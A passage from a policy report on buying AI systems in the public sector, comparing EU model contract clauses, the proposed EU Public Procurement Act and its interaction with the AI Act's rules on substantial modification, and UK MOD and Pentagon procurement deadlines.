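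The buyer has less control once the system is running. The template gives it no right to advance notice of a new model or to refuse one. The supplier must test in the buyer's own environment if asked, but only before delivery. An agency that wants to try each update on its own claims first, or keep the old version running during the trial, has to add those terms.

The procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy and security an "empty shell". The article leaves the standards to two annexes, and the template leaves one blank and the other almost blank. Some blanks are unavoidable because different systems need different error rates, but a missing accuracy level also undermines the rule on updates. If the buyer never fills one in, nobody can show that a new model has fallen below it, and a much worse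 model might not count as a substantial modification. The agencies most likely to rely on a template are also the least able to set that level themselves.

### The planned procurement law

SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, said in a position paper that European buying procedures frequently take 18 to 36 months (SPRIND, 2025). In that time, a developer could release 7 to 14 numbered models. SPRIND was campaigning for reform and gave the range as a general description, so its estimate is weaker evidence than a measured average.

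On 10 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act to replace the three directives that have governed public buying since 2014. The act would cut the number of procedures from five to three and give buyers more freedom to negotiate, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. The most useful of the three procedures for AI would be an innovation procedure. It would let a buyer start from a problem, test competing solutions and then buy the successful one without a second competition, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*.

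The proposal would also let buyers change a contract by up to 15% of its original value without a new procedure, because it deems such changes "non-substantial". The AI Act uses a similar term, "substantial modification", for something different. A supplier that replaces the model in a claims system at no extra charge would probably pass the procurement test easily, but the same swap could be a substantial modification under the AI Act and need a new assessment. Contract managers who know only the procurement rule could miss this.

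Critics want the law to give buyers more control over software after purchase. FSFE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026), from a group that campaigns for free software, argues that public bodies should have the right to use, study, share and improve what they buy. For AI, this would favour open-weight models, which an agency can keep running after the developer stops supporting them. That would solve the problem of forced retirement, but the agency would need its own computing power, and the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

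Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still agree on the text, and the law would apply two years after it enters into force. It is therefore unlikely to help any buyer before 2029. It would also do little to shorten the time agencies spend on testing.

### Deadlines and triggers compared

The British and European approaches hardly overlap. The MOD's targets cover military purchases, while the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A British commander may get a targeting tool under contract within three months, but the MOD's deadline does not require anyone to retest the tool when the model changes. Whether it is retested depends on the contract and on the MOD's separate internal rules for AI. A French or German benefits agency will have a legal trigger for reassessment but no limit on how long the purchase takes.

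The MOD's deadline also covers only the first contract, whereas the Pentagon's 30-day target applies to every new release. The British target is less risky because nobody has to rush an update into use to meet it, but it is also less useful to an agency that has already signed a contract and has a year-old model.

There is little evidence that either approach works. The MOD can point to its 31-day contracts, but it has not published contract times for each of the three groups since April, and an average time to contract would not show whether the products worked. The AI Act has produced no results yet because no supplier has had a legal duty to repeat a conformity assessment. The first results will come in 2028, after suppliers have had time to update systems sold under the new rules. Contracts that use the model clauses could show sooner whether suppliers report their updates honestly and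 whether buyers use their right to audit. Published criticism has so far addressed the wording of the clauses rather than how they have worked in contracts.
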